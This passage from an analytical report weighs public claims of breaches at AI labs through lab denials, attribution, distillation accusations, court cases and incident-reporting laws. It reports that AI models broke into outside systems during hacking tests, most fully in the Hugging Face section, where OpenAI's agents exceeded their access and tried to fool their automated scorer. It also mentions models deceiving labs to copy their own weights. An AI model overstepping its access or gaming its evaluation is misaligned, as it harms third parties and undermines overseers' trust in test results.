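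A lab's statement that it has "found no evidence of" a theft is only as informative as the search behind it. Suppose a search of the lab's logs would detect 80% of real thefts. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers a 40% belief in the claim to about 12%. If the search would detect only 10% of thefts, the ratio is 0.9 and belief falls only to about 38%. The lab could use the same wording in both cases, so its statement is more useful if it also says how far back the logs go and who examined them.

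The phrase "our core systems" has no fixed meaning. A company may not count a staff forum, a contractor's server or an engineer's laptop as core, even though any of them might hold valuable research.

If someone claims to have stolen a lab's source code and the lab says only that "customer data was not affected", it hasn't answered the claim, because a lab's weights, code and research notes aren't customer data.

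The adjectives in a lab's statement also matter. "Limited" doesn't specify an amount, and a denial of a "fresh" or "new" breach doesn't rule out an old one, as in the September 2026 dispute described in TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026).

### What a denial does to the odds

In the earlier invented case, a forum seller's sample raised the estimated chance of an intrusion to 40%. Suppose labs deny 90% of false claims and 40% of true ones, and respond to the rest as follows.

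| Lab's response | If the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 23% |
| Says nothing | 30% | 10% | 3 | 67% |
| Confirms it | 30% | 0% | Unlimited | 100% |

A denial roughly halves belief in the claim, which is useful but far from decisive. The effect of silence depends heavily on how the lab usually responds to claims. If it ignored 30% of false claims as well as 30% of true ones, its silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and belief would stay at 40%. Large companies ignore some reports because they are trivial. In 30 of the 86 immaterial cases in the study by Amir and colleagues, the company had not responded and the attack was minor.

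A specific denial should count for more than a vague one. If a lab states which account the intruder used, when, and which files that account could open, the seller can embarrass the lab by posting one file that isn't on the list. Few labs would take that risk if the claim were true. Suppose labs would issue such a denial for 60% of false claims but only 5% of true ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.08, and a 40% probability that the claim is true would fall to about 5%.

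The seller's response to a denial is also evidence, because a thief with more files has a good reason to publish some of them. Suppose 60% of truthful sellers would respond with convincing new material and 5% of liars could. A convincing response would then raise belief in the claim from 23% to 78%, and the lack of one would lower it to 11%.

These percentages are all invented, and good counts to replace them are hard to find. Some denials are well documented, though, and two from the spring of 2025 had very different outcomes.

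### Oracle and the two obsolete servers

On 20 March 2025 a hacker announced on a crime forum that he had broken into Oracle Cloud, and offered millions of records connected to more than 140,000 customer accounts. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack* reports that Oracle categorically denied a breach of Oracle Cloud. The hacker then began to leak data that security firms thought was probably genuine, and some customers recognised their own records.

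Oracle began telling customers privately, reportedly by word of mouth, that somebody had broken into some of its systems. On 7 April, 18 days after the forum post, it sent written notices. In them, Oracle repeated that its current cloud service, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), had not been breached, but acknowledged that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers that were never part of OCI".

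Oracle's denial was probably true in the narrowest sense. Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* reports that the breached servers belonged to Oracle Cloud Classic, an older service, as the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had suggested. A customer who read "no breach of Oracle Cloud" would hardly have guessed that the company was excluding Oracle Cloud Classic.

Oracle's later account is also doubtful. Computing reports that Oracle told customers the old system was last used in 2017, although the leaked data included entries from late 2024 and 2025. heise online's *Oracle intrusion* describes a sample that came directly from the hacker and contained email addresses, several kinds of password hash and timestamps up to March 2025, which is much more than user names.

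The hacker's claim wasn't entirely right either. Oracle said that nobody had entered a customer's systems, and the hacker admitted that he couldn't crack the passwords. But an outsider who read Oracle's first statement as a denial that anyone had stolen its data would have wrongly become more doubtful that a theft had happened. The mistake came to light within weeks only because the thief wanted publicity and leaked data. A thief who quietly kept the data would have had no reason to contradict Oracle.

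### Four half-truths for investors

American regulators have examined some companies' statements with access to internal records that outsiders almost never see. In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, charged four companies with misleading investors. All four had been victims of the intruder probably behind the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers tampered with a widely used program for managing computer networks. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the SEC's announcement.

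| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Intrusions were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had already taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | The intruder had accessed a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Only generic descriptions of intrusions and their risks | An intruder had got into its systems | $995,000 |
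| Mimecast | An account that left out what kind of code the intruder took and how many encrypted credentials he accessed | The attack was more serious than this account suggested | $990,000 |

The SEC accused each company of negligently making an intrusion sound smaller or less certain than it was, not of inventing a story. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Mimecast's case is the closest to a theft from an AI lab. A reader told only that an intruder took "some source code" can't tell whether it was for an old website or for the program that trains the company's best model. Unisys's wording is easy to miss, because nearly every listed company warns that hackers *could* break in. Such a warning isn't evidence that they haven't already done so.

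The SEC found these four while investigating companies that the SolarWinds attack might have affected. It was looking for misleading statements, so its findings can't show how common such statements are.

### CoreInjection and Check Point

Check Point, an Israeli security company, had to describe another intrusion five months later. In March 2025, a forum seller called CoreInjection advertised what he said were the company's internal files, including login details and network maps. SecurityWeek reported that Alon Gal, co-founder of the security company Hudson Rock, thought the seller's screenshots looked genuine, partly because the seller had a record of real leaks.

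Check Point replied that the material was old and that the seller was greatly exaggerating its importance. According to teiss, a security news site, the company said somebody had used stolen login details in December 2024 to enter one portal account with limited access. It said the intruder could have seen some account names with the products they used, contact names for three customers, and a list of employees' email addresses.

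Check Point admitted that someone had got in but denied that he had taken much, so its response could pass for either a confirmation or a denial. A spokesperson said the company "really wouldn't call it a breach", but TechRadar quoted this in an article titled *Security firm Check Point confirms data breach*.

The denial held up. When Group-IB asked CoreInjection for more proof, he sent what he called new evidence, but it was infostealer logs that were already public. Group-IB's article doesn't name the company, but the seller and the dispute are the same. Group-IB concluded that he might once have had some access, but that nothing he provided showed current access or sensitive data.

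An outsider could see that Check Point's denial was better than Oracle's without waiting for Group-IB, because it gave a date, a route and a list, any of which the seller could have disproved with one file. Check Point's earlier SEC penalty was a reason for some caution, but a company's past vagueness matters less when its new statement is easy to check.

Even this denial revealed that an intruder had been in a Check Point account in December. The public apparently hadn't known this until a seller's boasts prompted the denial in March.

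### What OpenAI's employees knew

OpenAI kept a more important intrusion out of the news for much longer. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article's two anonymous sources said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI.

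Executives told staff about the theft at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Both reasons may have been sincere, but neither depends on how valuable the stolen research was.

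Everyone at OpenAI knew about this incident, yet the public heard nothing for about 15 months. This weakens the common argument that a big theft couldn't stay secret because too many employees would know. The story came out after a dispute inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee who had written to the board about weak security, lost his job in spring 2024 and alluded to the incident on a podcast. He considered his dismissal political, while OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it.

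After the story became public, OpenAI told Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and that its board and employees had known about it since 2023. The statement doesn't use the words "hacker" or "stolen", but it makes sense only if there was an incident, so it counts as confirmation of the intrusion. It doesn't confirm what the hacker took, and that claim still rests on the newspaper's two sources.

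### When a lab admits an intrusion

OpenAI was much quicker in May 2026, when hackers put malware into TanStack, a set of free components that many programmers use to build websites. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reports that OpenAI published a notice the same week. OpenAI would have struggled to keep the incident quiet, since it was also making Mac users update its app.

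The malware had reached two employees' computers. OpenAI wrote in its notice that it had seen unauthorised access to some of its private code repositories, and that "only limited credential material" had left them. OpenAI had hired an outside firm to help investigate.

An outsider should treat these as two separate statements. There is little reason to doubt that intruders got into the repositories, because admitting it was against OpenAI's interest. The assurance that they took only some credentials was in OpenAI's interest, so it deserves the same scrutiny as any denial. It holds up fairly well, because the malware's publicly described purpose was to steal credentials and the outside investigators would have been a check on a false statement, though OpenAI had hired them. The remaining worry is what a thief could have done with the credentials before OpenAI replaced them.

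A confirmation can also mislead if a hacker uses it to support a much bigger claim. A seller who offered "OpenAI's complete source code" that month could have pointed to OpenAI's notice as proof.

### When a company refuses to answer

Silence is more informative when someone has asked a direct question and an innocent company could easily say no. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking skills, faced such a question in August 2026, after models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into real computer systems during its tests. A reporter asked whether other clients had had the same problem, and a spokesperson would not say, because an investigation was still under way (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

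Grossman and Milgrom's argument partly applies here, because outsiders could reasonably expect Irregular to know which clients' tests had gone wrong. But the investigation was unfinished, so, as in Dye's model, outsiders couldn't be sure the firm had the full answer yet. It might also have promised its clients confidentiality. If 95% of firms with more incidents to hide would decline to answer, and 60% of firms with none would too, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

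### What no news shows about a careful thief

Most of the time, nobody has claimed a theft or asked the lab about one. A year without any report of a theft does not prove that the lab's weights are safe, though it can look like a sign that they are.

Real intrusions can easily stay secret that long. OpenAI's forum intrusion became public about 15 months after the company's staff heard about it. Check Point's portal incident took at least three months to come out. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI became public on 18 September 2026, about twelve weeks after it happened by Deutscher's dates, or eight by Hacktron's own timeline. In that case, though, both sides had known from the first day, and the researchers always had an interest in publishing. These examples exclude intrusions that are still secret, so typical delays are probably longer.

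Part of Hacktron's route had also been open for some time. Deutscher reports that the developers of the faulty image component had fixed it about a year before, but the forum software still used the old version. Someone could have used the flaw during that year and kept quiet, so the lack of news doesn't show that nobody did.

How reassuring silence should be to an outsider depends on who the thief might be. A criminal who wants to sell a model has to advertise it, and an extortionist has to threaten to publish it. A government that steals weights for its own use has good reason to keep quiet, because it doesn't need a buyer and would lose any continuing access if the lab found out. The public would hear of such a theft only if the lab noticed it and someone then disclosed it.

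Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 4% chance that criminals have stolen a lab's weights and a separate 4% chance that a state has. Suppose also that news of the theft would come out within a year in 90% of the criminal cases but only 10% of the state cases. After a year without news, the chance of a criminal theft falls to about 0.4%, but the chance of a state theft falls only to 3.75%.

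## Who did it: attribution, accusations and court findings

Whether a stolen model is put up for sale or kept in a government's data centre depends on who took it, which is often harder to establish than the theft itself. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The tools worked, and software companies had to fix the flaws that the tools exploited, which left no doubt that a theft had happened. The group's identity has never been publicly established.

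### The clues investigators use

Investigators usually start with the servers, internet addresses and domain names behind an attack. If an address also turned up in an earlier intrusion, the same people may have carried out both. But attackers rent servers from companies that rent to anyone, and they sometimes take over each other's servers. In 2019 British and American agencies announced that a Russian group called Turla had hijacked the systems of Iranian hackers and used them against its own targets. A victim who traced an attack to those systems could easily have blamed Iran.

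Tools have a similar problem. Programmers reuse their own code, so a distinctive routine can link two attacks, but other people can reuse it too. EternalBlue, a tool that the Shadow Brokers published, appeared in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which the United States blamed on North Korea, and a month later in NotPetya, which the United States blamed on Russia. An attacker can now also use a coding model to write a new program for every attack, in any style.

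Working hours can suggest an attacker's time zone. In 2014 the security company FireEye examined malware from a group it called APT28 and found that the group had built 89% of it between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the time zone of Moscow and St Petersburg. But other places share that time zone, and an attacker can change a computer's clock or work at night.

What a thief takes can narrow the list of suspects. Someone who steals only the plans for a chip probably knows somebody who wants to build it. The theft of a leading lab's model weights narrows the list less, because almost any rival, government or criminal would want them.

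The best evidence of who carried out a hack often comes from spying on the hackers. In 2018 Dutch journalists reported that their country's intelligence service had broken into the network of a Russian group, Cozy Bear, and into a security camera that showed who entered its office. Such evidence is far harder to fake than a timestamp. Governments are least willing to publish this kind of evidence because the hackers would learn how they had been caught, so outsiders tend to see only the conclusion.

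### The Olympic Destroyer false flag

A false flag is a clue that an attacker plants to get somebody else blamed. In the best-known example in computer security, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Wi-Fi and the ticketing website during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018. Security companies soon found code in it that resembled the work of North Korean and Chinese groups.

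The most convincing clue was the Rich header, a small block of data that Microsoft's programming tools write into a program to record which tool versions built it. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Few people knew Rich headers existed, so forgery seemed unlikely.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header described a much older version of Microsoft's tools than the one used to build Olympic Destroyer, so somebody must have copied it from the Lazarus malware. Lazarus had little reason to forge its own header, so the clue that had implicated the group now suggested that someone else wanted North Korea to take the blame.

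Michael Matonis, a researcher at FireEye, eventually found a better lead in the attackers' infrastructure. He traced infected documents and domain names from the Olympic attack to earlier intrusions at American state election boards. In October 2020, 32 months after the ceremony, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. The officers were not in American custody, so the charges did not lead to a trial.

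Somebody stealing from an AI lab could lay a false trail much more easily, for example by leaving comments in Chinese or sending the files through a Chinese cloud provider. Either clue would fit a thief posing as Chinese almost as well as one who really was.

### What "high confidence" means

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a judgement made at several levels, rather than a technical puzzle with a yes-or-no answer. At the tactical level, investigators ask how intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, investigators combine the evidence to describe the whole campaign and the kind of group that could run it. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan also treat deciding how much to publish as part of the process.

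Confidence should usually fall as attribution moves from the intruders to the people who directed them. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that a known group carried out an intrusion. If it did, they are 80% sure that the group works for a particular company, and if that is also true, 70% sure that the company's managers ordered the theft. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. A headline naming the company could therefore be right about which group broke in, while the claim that managers ordered the theft is about as likely to be false as true.

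American intelligence agencies have rules for expressing uncertainty. Under their analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Analysts separately use a level of confidence to describe how good the evidence and reasoning are, so they can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Agencies can agree on a judgement but differ in their confidence. In January 2017 the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidential election, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

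The distinction matters for the joint advisory on Chinese distillation that the NSA and two other agencies issued in September 2026. According to Defense One, the agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. If they were using the word in its standard sense, they were leaving a 20% to 45% chance that the government did not know. Saying that the government knew is also a much weaker accusation than saying that it directed the companies. Private companies don't have to follow these rules, so each lab can decide for itself what "high confidence" means.

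### Ten days at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an unidentified intruder broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had run the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know whose agent it was or which language model powered it.

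The usual clues were little help. The agent worked from many temporary, isolated computing environments called sandboxes, and its controllers' instructions appeared to pass through public services, so there was no obvious server to trace. It seemed to be built on a framework for security research, but that does not identify who used it. The attack ran over a weekend, which revealed little about who was behind it because an AI agent can run on any day. Hugging Face considered two possibilities for the model, both of them wrong: a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or a freely downloadable one without such rules.

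On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some of their restrictions reduced. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's later investigation, as described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
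|---|---|
| 11–13 | The attack was at its height |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its models were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI said so publicly |

The decisive clue, on 20 July, was a set of Hugging Face credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's investigators found the credentials during their own inquiry and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them. The two companies had found the same credentials in separate records, which would be very unlikely if they were investigating different intrusions.

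Outsiders could not see the credentials, but OpenAI's admission was strong evidence by itself. Criminals sometimes take credit for attacks they didn't carry out, but a company has no such reason to confess falsely to breaking into another company, especially when the victim has gone to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies gave different accounts of how the agent had entered Hugging Face. They may have been describing different steps in an attack that had thousands, and neither disputed who was responsible.

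Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, posted on 21 July that the company had suspected a frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced models) because the agent was so sophisticated (Delangue, 2026). The suspicion was correct, but Hugging Face had not mentioned it in its public notice five days earlier. A guess made public only after the answer is known is not evidence of how reliable such guesses are. The agent's sophistication was also consistent with a criminal using a lab's model, which was one of the possibilities in the notice.

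The reported length of the delay depends on which start and end dates are used. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relayed a report of a ten-day gap, which matches the time from the start of the main attack on 11 July to the public admission. The delay is nine days if it is counted only to 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, and seven if it is counted from the end of the attack.

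OpenAI had the relevant records throughout. On 17 July it was still asking Hugging Face whether it was a victim. If a reporter had asked OpenAI that day whether it had attacked Hugging Face, an honest employee would probably have said no.

Working out why the models acted took longer than identifying them. OpenAI first said they were trying to get the solutions to the hacking test they were taking. On 26 August two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a different explanation, which Forlini reported. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The researchers needed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity to establish this, and few theft investigators will ever have comparable evidence.

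### Anthropic's evidence against three Chinese labs

At Hugging Face, outsiders knew about an intrusion for five days before they had a culprit. In disputes about distillation, by contrast, the accuser often names a suspect at once, and outsiders have to work out what, if anything, the suspect did.

When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February 2026, it gave more detail than most accusers do. It attributed each campaign "with high confidence" and listed the kinds of evidence it had used. Much of the evidence was request metadata, such as when and from where someone sent a question to a model.

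| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata that led to specific researchers; the accounts also shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; the timing also matched the company's public product plans |

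The accusation combines four claims: somebody sent these questions, that person worked for the company, the company trained a model on the answers, and the model owes a significant part of its ability to them. Anthropic's records are good evidence for the first claim and could be good evidence for the second. Support for the third depends on what the questions were. Anthropic described requests to grade answers against a set of rules and to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, both of which are much more useful for training a model than for ordinary work. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

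An innocent explanation is easier to imagine for DeepSeek than for the others. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so even an engineer there who only wanted help with his code would have to use a reseller and break the rules. Fifty engineers making 30 requests each per working day would reach DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in 100 working days, but would need more than 30 years to reach MiniMax's 13 million. DeepSeek's total therefore proves little by itself, though ordinary coding help wouldn't explain the synchronised accounts or the grading requests.

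The last step, Anthropic's claim that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", has the least support. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If each contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek collected about 300 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions used to train a large model. A small set of excellent examples can still improve a model a great deal, so the claim may be true, but counting exchanges can't establish it.

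Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic published no internet addresses, account records or dates of individual requests, and its one sample prompt was an approximation. It had privacy and security reasons for withholding details, since a full description would help the next distiller avoid detection. But it could have let an independent examiner check its conclusions against the logs. It had an even better opportunity with MiniMax, whose campaign it said it had detected before the model was released. It could have lodged a dated prediction with a third party of which skills the new model would gain, which would have been hard to dismiss afterwards.

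Other accusers partly support Anthropic's case. In the same month, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo alleging that DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries and unauthorised resellers to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank. OpenAI has its own logs, so its allegation is more than a repetition of Anthropic's, but it isn't fully independent because Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other labs.

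The American agencies' September advisory named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. The agencies might have had intercepted messages from inside the companies, or they might have relied largely on logs from the same labs, in which case the advisory would add expert review but little new evidence.

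### GPT-6 Astra and the replies

The next accusation had much less evidence behind it. On 28 October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story, identified the labs' new models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's upgraded V4.1-Flash 1017. It described the sources only as people with direct knowledge of the matter.

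DeepSeek released its upgrade on 17 October, about six weeks after Astra came out. That is long enough to collect Astra's answers and train an existing model further on them, though very short for building a large model from nothing. DeepSeek could also have improved its model in that time without using Astra.

Several outlets repeated the story within two days, but all relied on The Information. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) was unusually clear that the allegations rested largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence verified them. The day after the story broke, the Thai news site RYT9 reported that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented.

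In response to an earlier accusation, DeepSeek said that its V3 model had learned from naturally occurring web data and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's April 2026 article *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That denial doesn't rule out unintentional use, since the web is full of text that people generated with ChatGPT and a company could collect plenty of it without trying. It also covers only V3 and OpenAI's data, so it doesn't address whether DeepSeek used Claude's outputs or how it trained later models. Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to questions about the State Department's warning.

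China's government routinely rejects American accusations of technology theft, so a general denial from Beijing should hardly change anyone's estimate.

### What accusers have to gain

Labs have a commercial interest in accusing Chinese rivals. Cheap Chinese models compete with theirs, and customers may hesitate to use a model they think is stolen or that might become illegal. An accusation also gives investors a reassuring explanation of how a rival with fewer chips caught up quickly.

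Anthropic was open about its policy interest. It has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and critics cite strong Chinese models as proof that the limits don't work. Anthropic argued that the models' progress depended partly on distillation, and that distillation on this scale required advanced chips, so the accusations strengthened the case for the limits. That argument relies on the claim that distillation explains much of the Chinese labs' success, which is the weakest part of the accusation.

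Governments have motives too. The White House made its own accusation in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) pointed out that President Trump was due in Beijing a month later to seek economic concessions. In July, after accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the US Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions within weeks. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American companies use them. He also has an interest, since people who run those models need chips.

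A motive to accuse makes an accusation less informative, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose a neutral observer would publicly accuse 60% of guilty companies and 3% of innocent ones. Its accusation would have a likelihood ratio of 20. If a rival would accuse 90% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent, its accusation would have a ratio of only 3, because it would accuse innocent companies ten times as often.

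For the same reason, it matters when somebody with a motive to accuse holds back. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models to make Kimi K3. He may have had no evidence, or evidence that OpenAI didn't want to reveal. His answer should lower belief in the accusation slightly.

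Anthropic is unlikely to have invented 16 million exchanges. Employees could expose the lie, the agencies would probably want to see the logs, and admitting to roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts was embarrassing. Exaggerating what the exchanges achieved would be much safer, because almost nobody could prove it wrong. An outsider can therefore reasonably believe that the large-scale querying happened but remain unsure how much it helped.

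### Linwei Ding and the Google files

A court can make accusers show their evidence and let the accused challenge it. The best example involving an AI company is the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer in the earlier list of claims.

According to the indictment, Ding began copying confidential files in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Google did not discover the copying until it reviewed his past network activity, after learning in late December 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a company's chief executive.

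Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft, and in February 2025 expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15.

The verdict settles who took the files, which outsiders can seldom determine. Prosecutors also had to persuade the jury that the files contained trade secrets. Ding's lawyers disputed this, arguing that Google had made the documents available to thousands of employees. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled, but not that the government had asked him to do it.

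Some common descriptions of the case go further than the charges did. Axios wrote that prosecutors had indicted the engineer for stealing the secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The jury could convict the engineer for copying or possessing the files with the necessary intent, without deciding whether either company received them. The secrets were details of the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to build and run its AI supercomputers, not the weights of a Google model.

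The verdict came about three years and eight months after the first file was copied. For the first 19 months, Google apparently didn't know that anything had been taken. The criminal case then took almost 23 months, even though the suspect was in California and Google had the logs and was eager to help. A court finding is the strongest attribution an outsider is likely to get, but it will usually come long after anyone needed to act on the claim.

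### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Civil lawsuits produce documents sooner, but the early filings contain mostly one side's account. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had worked on its Grok models. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files to a personal device in July, shortly after selling about $7 million of xAI shares, and that he had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he admitted taking files when the company confronted him.

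Within a week, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Her temporary restraining order was an emergency measure to prevent harm while the case continued, not a finding that he was guilty. A judge can grant such an order on limited evidence, sometimes before the other side has had a proper chance to answer.

In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described possible misconduct by former employees but had not adequately alleged that OpenAI encouraged them to take anything or used what they took. Her ruling cleared neither Li nor OpenAI, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the accusations, if true, would break the law.

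The two rulings came six months apart, and neither decided whether Li had stolen xAI's secrets. For an outsider, the most useful part of such a case may be the sworn statements and computer records that emerge later, if the two sides don't settle first.

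## What the law makes labs report, and who gets to see it

Court cases can take years to produce evidence, whereas California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents within days. But the theft of a leading model probably wouldn't appear quickly in an official record that outsiders can see, because a lab has to report stolen weights as such only if somebody is hurt, and even then the report is secret.

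### Only if somebody is hurt

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or exfiltration of them, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

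An injury as minor as a broken wrist would be enough to require a report, but the lab's own financial loss would not, however large. The law does cover incidents that cause more than $1 billion in property damage, but only when the model itself does something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, and a person copying a file doesn't qualify. A fall in the lab's valuation wouldn't count toward the $1 billion either, because lost equity value is not property damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

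A lab must also report when a model deceives it to get around the lab's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The rule applies even if no one is injured, so it might cover a model that secretly copied its own weights out of the lab, but it wouldn't cover ordinary theft by a person.

The injury condition is also hard to apply, because a stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, where the lab can't monitor it. If someone used the copy to plan an attack that injured people, the lab might never learn that its model was involved.

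New York nearly had a broader rule. An early version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have made labs report stolen weights if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 kept this wording, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same injury condition as SB 53 and takes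 effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the lab determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a lab can't delay its report indefinitely by prolonging its investigation. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million fails to report, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Those penalties are small for such a company, especially if it would lose a major customer over the news.

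Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same injury condition and a 72-hour deadline, and directs reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The signed act's core requirements are substantially the same as California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in January 2028. The earlier bill sets that date for safety plans and audits but not for incident reports.

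None of the three laws lists stolen source code as an incident. They define a model weight as a numerical parameter, so someone could take all of a lab's training code without triggering the rule on weights, even if people were later hurt. The laws also don't apply to a supplier such as Mercor unless it trains a frontier model itself.

In California, a lab could have to tell the public about a fairly minor theft of customer logins but not about the theft of its best model's weights. The state's older data-breach law requires a company to notify Californians if a thief takes their email addresses together with the passwords to their accounts. If the company notifies more than 500 Californians, it must also send a sample of the notice to the attorney general, who publishes it.

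### Five days in Europe

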